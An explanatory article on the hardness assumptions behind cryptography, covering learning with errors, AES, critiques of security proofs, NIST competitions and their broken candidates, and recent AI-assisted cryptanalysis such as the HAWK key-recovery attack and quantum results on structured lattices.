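Rabin's scheme is secure only if factoring is hard for the numbers people generate as keys, not just for some numbers. This difficulty is common in cryptography, because a problem can be very hard in its worst cases but easy for most randomly chosen ones. In 2005, Oded Regev showed how to avoid this difficulty for a problem called learning with errors.

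The task is to find secret numbers from linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Regev's survey *The Learning with Errors Problem* gives an example with four unknowns, where only remainders after division by 17 count. One of the equations is

$$14s_1 + 15s_2 + 5s_3 + 2s_4 \approx 8 \pmod{17}.$$

The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). This makes the left side 262, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the equation is off by one. If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them by the elimination method taught in school. But elimination adds and subtracts equations, and with many unknowns the errors build up until the answer can't be recovered. The best algorithms in Regev's survey take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

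Regev's *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024), a revised version of the 2005 paper, connects this problem to lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Given a description of the grid in terms of long, skewed steps, it is hard to find short ones. Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short steps in every lattice, including the hardest. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

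1. Pick many lattice points at random from a very wide bell curve centered on the origin. This is easy if the curve is wide enough.
2. Take a point close to the dual lattice, a second grid that the first one determines. Each lattice point from step 1 gives an approximate equation for the coordinates of the nearest dual-lattice point. Together these are an instance of learning with errors, so the assumed method can solve them and find that nearest point.
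3. Use this ability in a quantum computation that produces new points of the original lattice, from a bell curve less than half as wide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new points until the curve is so narrow that the points are close to the origin, which makes them short steps.

Only step 3 needs a quantum computer. Regev saw no use on an ordinary computer for a program that finds the nearest grid point, because the obvious way to make an input is to pick a grid point and nudge it, which means the answer is already known. *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, by Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, later proved a version of the result that doesn't need quantum computation.

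Schemes based on plain learning with errors need large keys, on the order of $n^2$ numbers for $n$ unknowns. Designers can reduce this to about $n$ by generating whole groups of equations from a single one. This amounts to using structured lattices, and the corresponding theorem covers only lattices with the same symmetry. Regev thought it reasonable to assume that problems on these lattices are hard too, but left open the possibility that they are easier.

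### What AES rests on

AES has no theorem like Rabin's or Regev's, so no proof shows that the term $\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{AES}}(B)$ in the counter-mode bound is small. Naor observed that AES and its predecessor DES don't seem to give any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". Cryptographers instead assume directly that AES behaves like a random permutation, and the evidence for this assumption is that decades of attacks have failed.

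Some block ciphers have reductions based on the hardness of factoring, but according to Naor, AES is several orders of magnitude faster. Aumasson points out that a reduction also needs mathematical structure, which designers of symmetric ciphers try to eliminate because attackers can use it too. His example is VSH, a hash function built on RSA-like operations. VSH has a proof that finding two inputs with the same output is hard, but it turned out that someone could work backwards from an output to an input.

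If one-way functions exist, then so do secure block ciphers, although AES might not be one of them. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a generator of random-looking bits, and other researchers showed how to build block ciphers from such generators.

Public-key encryption seems to need more than one-way functions. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo named the worlds we might be living in, including Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible, and Cryptomania, where public-key encryption is also possible. Regev's survey places hash functions and digital signatures in Minicrypt, and public-key encryption and the more elaborate tools built on it in Cryptomania. Better algorithms for a few structured problems could therefore end public-key encryption as people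 now use it, while leaving symmetric ciphers intact. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might do this.

### Assumptions that someone can refute

An unproved assumption is more useful if there is a clear way to disprove it. Naor classified assumptions by how easily someone could disprove them publicly, ideally by solving a posted challenge.

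| Naor's class | How to test the assumption | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Post a short challenge and check the answer quickly | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | Post a challenge that may have to be much longer if attacks succeed only rarely | RSA is hard to reverse |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Run the attacker's program and see whether it wins | A block cipher or signature scheme is secure |
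| None of these | No clear test | "Knowledge of exponent" |

The length of the challenge matters because an attack might work only occasionally. If someone could factor one key in a million, keys that rely on factoring would be too weak for many purposes, but a challenge with a single number would almost certainly not reveal the weakness. Naor's solution is to post a short condition that millions of numbers satisfy and let the solver factor any one of them. He knew of no such condition for RSA, so that challenge has to list the instances one by one.

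The assumption that AES is secure falls into the "somewhat falsifiable" class. In the distinguishing game, the attacker can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones, which no fixed challenge can reproduce. Someone could easily post some plaintexts with their ciphertexts and ask for the key, but this would test only the narrower claim that the key is hard to recover from those pairs.

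The knowledge-of-exponent assumption holds that any program that can produce a certain kind of pair of numbers must be using a particular secret exponent, which another program could extract. Refuting it would require showing that no extracting program exists. Such assumptions are still in use. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* explains that the known ways to make very short proofs of general computations rely either on them or on idealized models.

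A precise assumption also lets many attackers work on the same target, if they have a reason to. Koblitz and Menezes argue in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that attackers have little reason to work on obscure assumptions. If a researcher disproves an assumption used in only one security proof, the scheme's promoters can point out that the scheme itself is unbroken and publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption.

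Some obscure assumptions failed quickly once people studied them. One encryption scheme relied on a new problem about quadratic equations, with parameters that were supposed to give at least 80-bit security. Martin Albrecht and colleagues recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. Another scheme, designed for 128-bit security, was broken in a few seconds. From 2013 onwards, cryptographers proposed four versions of an assumption about multilinear maps, and others showed that all four were false.

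Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai have warned of an absurd end point in which the assumption behind a scheme is simply that the scheme is secure. AES already rests on such an assumption, but unlike a one-off scheme, it has a huge number of systems relying on the same assumption, so a cryptanalyst who refuted it would become famous.

### Where security proofs fail

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have criticized security proofs since 2004. In their first article, *Another look at "provable security"*, they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers. Their later survey describes what can go wrong with security proofs.

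A proof may be about a slightly different system from the one in use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an $x$ and a $y$ coordinate, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this is secure. The proof assumed that devices calculated the six digits from the whole points, but real devices used only the $x$ coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could replace both $y$ coordinates with zero. The six digits still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero.

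A definition of security can also be so weak that every system satisfies it. In the blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalled a colleague whose formula was supposed to mean that an operating system had no leaks. Lipton proved on the blackboard that the formula was true of any function, and the colleague said they would have to find another formula.

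Some security proofs are wrong. The encryption scheme OCB2 appeared in 2004 with a security proof and became an international standard in 2009. Researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important security proofs with errors, seven of which first appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences. They blame tight deadlines and reviewers who aren't expected to read the appendices where authors put their proofs.

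Even a correct proof may guarantee very little at realistic parameter sizes. The tightness gap measures how much efficiency is lost in turning an attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. For Rabin's scheme the gap is about 2. For Regev's theorem, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of $2^{504}$ with reasonable parameters. A practical attack on learning with errors would then show only that a quantum computer could solve the lattice problem in $2^{504}$ times the attack's running time, which would be unsurprising. The signature scheme MQDSS also has a correct but loose proof. Its designers chose parameters for 128-bit security based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in $2^{95}$ operations, without contradicting the proof.

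At the parameter sizes people use, confidence in learning with errors comes largely from failed attacks, much as it does for AES. Regev's theorem is still good evidence that any general weakness in random instances would also be present in the hardest lattices.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich called the criticisms in the first article "utterly wrong". He argued that attackers do what designers didn't expect, so cryptography needs rigorous analysis more than any other discipline does. He answered the objection that designers might as well assume their system is secure by arguing that people can evaluate a simple, familiar assumption more easily than a complicated new one. He thought mistakes were a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully rather than abandon it.

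Critics and defenders of security proofs disagree less than their language suggests. Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs force authors to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. They would rather call a proof an "argument", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty. Lipton, himself a theorist, thought Koblitz had made some serious points.

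Language models have since added to the evidence that published proofs contain many errors. In 2026 Aumasson asked several models to look for bugs in security proofs from that year's Eurocrypt papers, and they found problems in most of the proofs. He noted that a result can be true even if its proof is faulty. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that models also found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme.

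Computers can check proofs as well as find holes in them, but tools for checking game-based proofs in the proof language Lean are still developing, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Checking a proof also can't repair a faulty model of the system. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, that misleads a client about which party it is connected to. Researchers had already analyzed the affected part of the protocol by hand and with automated tools.

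## Public contests and the candidates they eliminated

Confidence in AES comes from decades of failed attacks, and NIST organized the first years of those attacks as a competition. NIST later ran similar competitions for other kinds of cryptography. In the post-quantum competition, about half of the original candidates have failed, some very late.

### The AES competition

NIST opened the AES competition in 1997 to replace DES, whose 56-bit keys a determined attacker could by then find by trying every possibility. Anyone in the world could enter. A candidate had to handle 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Its designers had to publish a full specification, working code and their own analysis of known attacks, and let everyone use the cipher for free if it won.

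Fifteen ciphers qualified for NIST's AES contest in 1998, from companies such as IBM and Deutsche Telekom and from academic cryptographers in several countries. NIST published the designs, held three public conferences and invited comments. Many of the attacks came from rival teams, who knew the subject and wanted to win. Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, in August 1998, and six cryptographers, including designers of the competing ciphers Serpent and Twofish, soon found an attack that needs $2^{64}$ chosen plaintexts. Collecting that many is impractical, but Magenta still fell far short of the $2^{128}$ steps it was supposed to withstand.

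Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, cites an estimate that researchers publicly broke about a third of the 15 AES candidates within 12 months. In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Some of the ten it dropped were unbroken but were slow or offered little that a finalist didn't.

Attacks had already eliminated weak candidates, but nobody found a serious attack on any of the five finalists during the following year. NIST judged all five secure enough and chose Rijndael in October 2000, largely because it ran well on everything from smart cards to servers, although NIST rated Serpent's security margin higher.

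### Rainbow and SIKE

A large quantum computer would break RSA and the other public-key schemes in common use, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements. It posted 69 complete submissions the following year. Researchers broke 21 of them in the first round, by Bernstein's count, some almost immediately. One attack on Edon-K recovered the secret in less than a minute. Another decrypted SRTPI messages faster than the intended recipient could.

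Other candidates failed much later. Rainbow is a signature scheme whose public key is a large set of quadratic equations. The key's owner knows a hidden layered structure that makes the equations easy to solve. Its designers published the scheme in 2005, and by 2022 it was one of three finalists for signatures. That year Ward Beullens showed how to recover the secret key of the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

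SIKE got further still, and NIST kept it for a fourth round of study when it chose the first schemes to standardize in July 2022. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. A SIKE secret is a map between elliptic curves, and the public key reveals where that map sends certain points. Castryck and Decru used this information and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the map. Their attack on the smallest version took about an hour at first, and Bernstein gives the time as about ten minutes on a single processor core. Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler later broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

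NIST wanted a wider choice of signature schemes, so it started a separate competition for them. According to the timeline on the Hawk website, 40 candidates entered the first round in July 2023, 14 reached the second in October 2024 and nine reached the third in May 2026. A candidate could advance despite a weakness. In February 2026, Le's *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* announced an attack that reduces the security of 8 of the 11 proposed versions of SNOVA, but SNOVA is still among the nine schemes listed in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

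### HAWK's hidden symmetry

HAWK, the only lattice-based candidate, was also on that list. It starts from the simplest lattice, the square grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and hides it behind a skewed description.

In a two-dimensional example, the owner secretly picks the steps (2, 1) and (5, 3), which together can reach every point of the grid. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and their dot product, 13. An attacker must use these three numbers to find which combinations of the steps run along the grid lines. This is easy here because three times the first step minus the second has a squared length of $9 \times 5 - 6 \times 13 + 34 = 1$, so it must be a unit step along the grid. HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions, and the best methods for finding such combinations take exponential time.

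To keep its keys small, HAWK groups the coordinates into polynomials in a symbol $\zeta$, where $\zeta^n = -1$. Each polynomial has $n$ coefficients, and $n$ is the number in the scheme's name. This grouping gives the grid extra symmetries. One of them, $\tau$, replaces $\zeta$ with $-\zeta$, which flips the sign of every second coefficient.

Cryptographers already suspected that symmetries might be dangerous. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found one that broke an assumption in HAWK's security argument, and the designers amended the assumption to exclude it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved that knowing one more symmetry of the public lattice would roughly halve the bits of work needed to recover the key, but they did not provide such a symmetry.

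Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the seven-round AES attack, supplied it. Write the secret key as a matrix $B$ and let $\tau(B)$ be the same matrix after the sign flips. The attack looks for

$$V = B^{-1}\,\tau(B).$$

An attacker knows neither $B$ nor $\tau(B)$, but $V$ satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. Their integer solutions form a new lattice with $n$ dimensions, half as many as the original, and $V$ is one of its $n + 2$ shortest vectors. A simple odd-or-even test separates $V$ and $-V$ from the rest. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns $V$ into a key that signs messages as well as the owner's.

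Earlier attacks used a different symmetry, which replaces $\zeta$ with $1/\zeta$. In the same construction, this symmetry gives a lattice with $3n/2$ dimensions, so it saves much less.

The amount of computation a lattice attack requires depends mainly on the largest dimension in which the attacker has to find a shortest vector exactly, and it grows exponentially with that dimension.

| Version | Dimension before | Dimension after | Cost before | Cost after |
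|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | $2^{150}$ | at most $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | $2^{288}$ | at most $2^{182}$ |

The estimates for HAWK-256 come from Anthropic, while those for the larger versions count logic gates, so they aren't on the same scale. Straznickas and Weis put the work previously needed to break HAWK-256 at $2^{62}$. For HAWK-512 they also give a less rigorous estimate of about $2^{81}$ gates. Nobody can carry out $2^{108}$ operations, and even $2^{81}$ would be an enormous undertaking. But NIST requires every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it puts at $2^{143}$ gates. HAWK-512 used to meet that requirement narrowly and now falls far short of it.

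Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and one labeled the central idea infeasible before another made it work. The person supervising them was not a lattice specialist.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They explained on their website that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal.

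Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He said that he and his colleagues had knowingly pushed for maximum efficiency and gone "one step too far". A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, so HAWK would probably have been broken soon anyway.

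HAWK and SIKE failed in similar ways. Each relied on a general problem that still looks hard, but its designers used a special case with extra structure to make the scheme practical, and attackers exploited that structure.

### How often candidates fail

Bernstein wanted to know how reliable this kind of selection is. He counted a submission as broken if published attacks made its smallest version easier to break than AES-128. Where the literature was unclear, he counted the scheme as unbroken. The table shows how the 69 post-quantum submissions had fared by November 2023, with schemes that later merged counted separately.

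| Group | Schemes | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, picked by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not picked | 20 | 2 | 10% |

For 20 of these 33 failures, someone could run the attack on a real computer. The attacks on the other 13 would take an estimated $2^{35}$ to $2^{121}$ operations.

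The schemes NIST chose did worse than those it passed over. Bernstein calculated that choosing 28 of the 48 schemes at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. He suggested that NIST may have favored faster schemes, which may be less secure, or that the schemes it chose attracted more attackers.

He also noted that the calculation wrongly treats every failure as independent. Four of the ten failed picks used the same kind of code and were broken together, and two others, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, were closely related and were broken by a single paper. Counting each family once leaves 6 failures among 24 picks and 2 among the other 20. Choosing at random would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The evidence for a high overall failure rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that NIST chose badly.

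AES survived a public contest that eliminated broken candidates, so a fair comparison with learned defenses would include the ciphers that failed. As Bernstein pointed out, any process that rejects broken schemes will choose only schemes that are unbroken on the day of selection. The fact that AES was unbroken in October 2000 is weak evidence of its strength, because NIST would have dropped it otherwise.

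AES's record since its selection is much better evidence. NIST couldn't have used that record to choose the winner, so survivorship doesn't explain why AES has lasted. The four losing finalists haven't suffered a practical break either, and at least one of them should have by now if AES were merely the luckiest of five mediocre ciphers.

The post-quantum selections had a worse start. Attackers broke four of the 28 (LUOV, NTS-KEM, Rainbow and SIKE) within five years. The same agency ran both contests in much the same way, so the procedure alone can't explain the difference. Experience probably helped the earlier contest, since by 1998 cryptographers had spent more than 20 years attacking DES. It also matters that public-key schemes need mathematical structure that symmetric ciphers can do without. Matthew Green points out on Cryptography Engineering that people know only a handful of suitable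 structures and too few researchers have studied them.

### Why people attack, and how others check

A contest works only if skilled people want to break the entries. In cryptography, an attack on a well-known scheme is a good publication. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the best paper at Crypto 2026 was an attack, partly on weakened versions of the McEliece encryption scheme. Organizers also ask for attacks. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (December 2025), Liu encouraged people on NIST's behalf to attack the signature candidates and look for errors in their proofs. In its May 2026 report, NIST asked specifically for more analysis of the problem behind HAWK, ten weeks before the attack appeared.

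Designers publish weakened versions of their schemes for attackers to practice on. One of these, HAWK-256, was never meant for real use, but it let Straznickas and Weis run their whole attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program finishes by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with HAWK's official software. Anyone can repeat the test with a new key, without having to trust the attackers or follow their mathematics.

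Some organizations also pay for successful attacks. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes of up to $10,000 for breaking weakened McEliece keys. The hardest key anyone broke before the deadline was rated 83, meaning that a crude search would take about $2^{83}$ steps. In 2026 Saarinen used AI to develop an attack that broke a key rated 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for certain parameters and doesn't threaten the version of McEliece that people would use, but it shows that a rating based on crude search can greatly overstate how hard a key is to break.

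Implementing proposed attacks also exposes the ones that don't work. In June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn published a proposed attack on HAWK that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's, because its running time would have grown only polynomially. It depended on four plausible but unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models. With $n = 8$ the step he was testing succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries, and with $n = 16$ it failed in all 51. He traced the failure to the fourth assumption and published his analysis ten days after the original paper. Ling later acknowledged that one of the assumptions was invalid.

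### A benchmark made of old candidates

Schemes that lost past contests are now useful for testing AI. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) uses 191 schemes, mostly from four NIST competitions, to measure whether language models can find attacks that run in practice. The model gets a scheme's source code and has to write a program that wins a security game, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate computer holds the secrets, answers only the queries that the game allows, and then tests the finished program on fresh keys. In games where a guess is right half the time, the program has to win at least 17 rounds out of 20, which would happen by guessing about once in a thousand attempts.

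Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of those schemes, with Claude Mythos 5 breaking the most. The models may have reproduced some of the attacks from their training data. None broke SIKE, because implementing the known attack took more time than was available.

The other 142 schemes had no known attack fast enough for the test. Models broke 14 of them at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited mistakes in the submitted code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the other two schemes, KINDI and SpoC, had flawed designs. KINDI's security proof was faulty. SpoC, a cipher from NIST's competition for small devices, skips an initial scrambling step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Two models independently found that an attacker could use this to recover the full 128-bit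 key with two queries.

SpoC had been public for years, and its flaw is simple. Fluri and colleagues point out that many eliminated candidates have received little attention since they left their contests, so they may have no known attacks only because few people looked. AI makes it easy to look again. But the benchmark accepts only attacks that finish within a time limit, so it would have excluded the attack on HAWK-512, which ended the scheme's candidacy even though nobody can run the attack.

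## How deployed cryptography weakens and is replaced

HAWK failed before anyone depended on it. A standard in use is harder to give up because everyone who relies on it has to change their software or hardware, which takes years. Those users need warning, and users of three well-known standards had 8 to 20 years' warning.

| Standard | Published | Serious public warning | First practical break | Warning time |
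|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1977, a costed design for a key-search machine | 1997 | 20 years |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996, a collision in its core component | 2004 | 8 years |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005, an attack on the full function | 2017 | 12 years |

### DES, MD5 and SHA-1

DES had a 56-bit key, which allowed only $2^{56}$ keys, or about 72 million billion. In 1977, when DES became a standard, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine that could find a key in about a day and would cost about $20 million. Nobody is known to have built it. In 1997 volunteers pooled their computers over the internet and found a key in about three months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, so trying every key would have taken about nine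 days.

Apart from its short key, the design of DES held up well. The best attack other than trying keys, by Mitsuru Matsui, needed $2^{43}$ known plaintexts, or about 70 terabytes encrypted under one key. That much data was harder to obtain than the Electronic Frontier Foundation's key-search machine. NIST withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after that machine found a DES key.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint, 128 bits long for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Digital signatures cover only the fingerprint, so an attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide can get the first signed and move the signature to the second. Collisions always exist, and hashing about $2^{n/2}$ random files is enough to find one for an $n$-bit fingerprint. This takes about $2^{64}$ operations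 for MD5 and $2^{80}$ for SHA-1, and an attack counts as a break only if it takes fewer.

In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's core component, but not in the full function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented collisions for the full function in 2004, and within two years others could make them on a laptop in about a minute. Many organizations kept using MD5. In 2008 researchers used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012 analysts found that Flame, a spying program, had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update.

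SHA-1's users made better use of their warning. Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack in 2005 that needed $2^{69}$ operations. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI used about $2^{63}$ operations to produce two PDF files with the same fingerprint. That was roughly 60 times fewer operations, and computers had improved too. By then the main browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, or were about to. The attacks on SHA-1 were differential, and Aumasson notes that they relied on differences with exceptionally high probability.

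### Why public-key schemes are more exposed

A public key is a mathematical problem that its owner publishes while keeping the answer secret. The designer needs a problem that is easy to create together with its answer but hard to solve from scratch. The mathematical structure that makes this possible may also help an attacker find the answer. Users of a symmetric cipher publish nothing about the key, so its designers can mix the bits in any way that someone with the key can undo.

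Ian Cassels, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, said that cryptography mixes mathematics with muddle, and that without the muddle an attacker can use the mathematics against you. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who led the Twofish team in the AES contest, borrows this remark and argues in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that public-key schemes have a much higher ratio of mathematics to muddle. He considers lattice schemes the easiest targets because they are newer, RSA the hardest, and elliptic curves in between. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, likewise sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematical discoveries.

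RSA shows how a problem with mathematical structure can become easier to solve over time. In 1977 its inventors published a challenge that required factoring a 129-digit number, which they estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the number in 1994 after eight months of work. Better factoring algorithms account for much of the gap between the estimate and the result. NIST now rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 128-bit AES key.

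A structured scheme can also fail without any gradual wear, as SIKE did in 2022.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found a much faster way to factor integers, but it needs a quantum computer. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many values, called a superposition, and calculate with all of them together. Reading the result gives only one value, so a useful algorithm must make wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other.

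Shor turned factoring into a search for repetition. To factor 77, for example:

1. Pick a number such as 12 and take the remainders of its powers after division by 77. They are 12, 67, 34, 23, 45, 1, and then the same six again, so the period is 6.
2. Take the remainder halfway through the period, which is 34. Its square leaves a remainder of 1, so 77 must divide $34^2 - 1 = 33 \times 35$.
3. Find the greatest common divisor of 77 and each of these two numbers. For 33 it is 11, and for 35 it is 7.

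If the period is odd, or the halfway remainder is 76, the method fails and the user picks another starting number. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, which for a 2,048-bit key can be a number with hundreds of digits. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of exponents, then applies a Fourier transform, the operation used to find the pitch of a sound. A few runs of this procedure reveal the period.

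Shor's algorithm would let a large enough quantum computer break RSA by finding how often a sequence of numbers repeats. Longer keys are little defense because, with ordinary methods of multiplication, the work grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so doubling the key makes the attack only about eight times harder. A similar search for repetition also breaks Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key methods of the past few decades.

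AES has no known repetition of this kind. The best general quantum method against it, which Lov Grover published in 1996, searches $N$ keys in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. That is $2^{64}$ steps for AES-128 and $2^{128}$ for AES-256, and the steps are hard to divide among many machines. Users can therefore counter Grover's algorithm by choosing a longer key.

Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm on real keys, but Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* predicts that someone will eventually build one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million quantum bits. Gidney cut the estimate to under a million in 2025. Eavesdroppers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

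This is why NIST started the post-quantum contest, and in August 2024 it published the first three standards. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, ML-DSA makes digital signatures, and SLH-DSA makes signatures using only hash functions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use learning with errors over structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM. The switch to post-quantum signatures is slower because a future quantum computer could decrypt old messages but couldn't forge a signature in time to fool someone today.

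### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results that an internal research version of Claude had found. One gives a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers.

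The lattices in question consist of $k$ blocks, each described by polynomials with $n$ coefficients. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

If $k$ stays fixed, this is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is quasi-polynomial and grows far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring hidden constants, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises $n^{\log_2 n}$ from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. An exponential attack that takes $2^{64}$ steps when $n$ is 256 would take $2^{128}$ when $n$ is 512.

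The hidden constants matter greatly for real keys because they multiply the exponent. An exponent 16 times larger turns $2^{64}$ into $2^{1024}$. CIRG estimated that, even under assumptions that favor the attacker, $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way. Known attacks need vastly less computation and are still out of reach.

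The advantage also appears only as $n$ grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and add blocks to increase security. Adding blocks increases $k$, which raises the exponent in the formula and makes this attack harder too.

CIRG nevertheless expects people to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter at the sizes in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer resources. It also suggests using the highest security level each application can support.

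Anthropic reported no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of schemes that use unstructured lattices, and says other results in the papers strengthen those schemes' theoretical basis. Regev had left open the possibility that structured lattices were easier to attack, and they are now known to be easier for quantum computers to attack at very large sizes.

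There is also evidence that structured and plain learning with errors differ in hardness at realistic sizes. Security estimates usually ignore the structure, but *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) showed that attackers can use its symmetries to improve on the corresponding attacks on plain learning with errors. Avoiding the structure makes keys larger, however. At the lowest security level, FrodoKEM, which uses plain learning with errors, has public keys about 12 times as large as ML-KEM's.

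Two earlier claims of fast quantum algorithms for lattice problems had failed. Yilei Chen posted one in April 2024 and withdrew it that month after someone found a bug (Aaronson 2024, *That IACR preprint*). fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* reports that the other, posted by Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services in August 2026, was also wrong. Anthropic published computer-checked proofs with its papers, so this result is better supported.

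### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, a month before the lattice papers, OpenAI refuted a more general belief about hard problems. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains the problem with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every rule, or show that none exists. With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ settings.

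All known shortcuts still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would always be true, an idea that became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's model found a subexponential-time algorithm, meaning its running time eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every positive constant $c$.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless there are at least $2^{131071}$ switches or rules, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. The result also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*.

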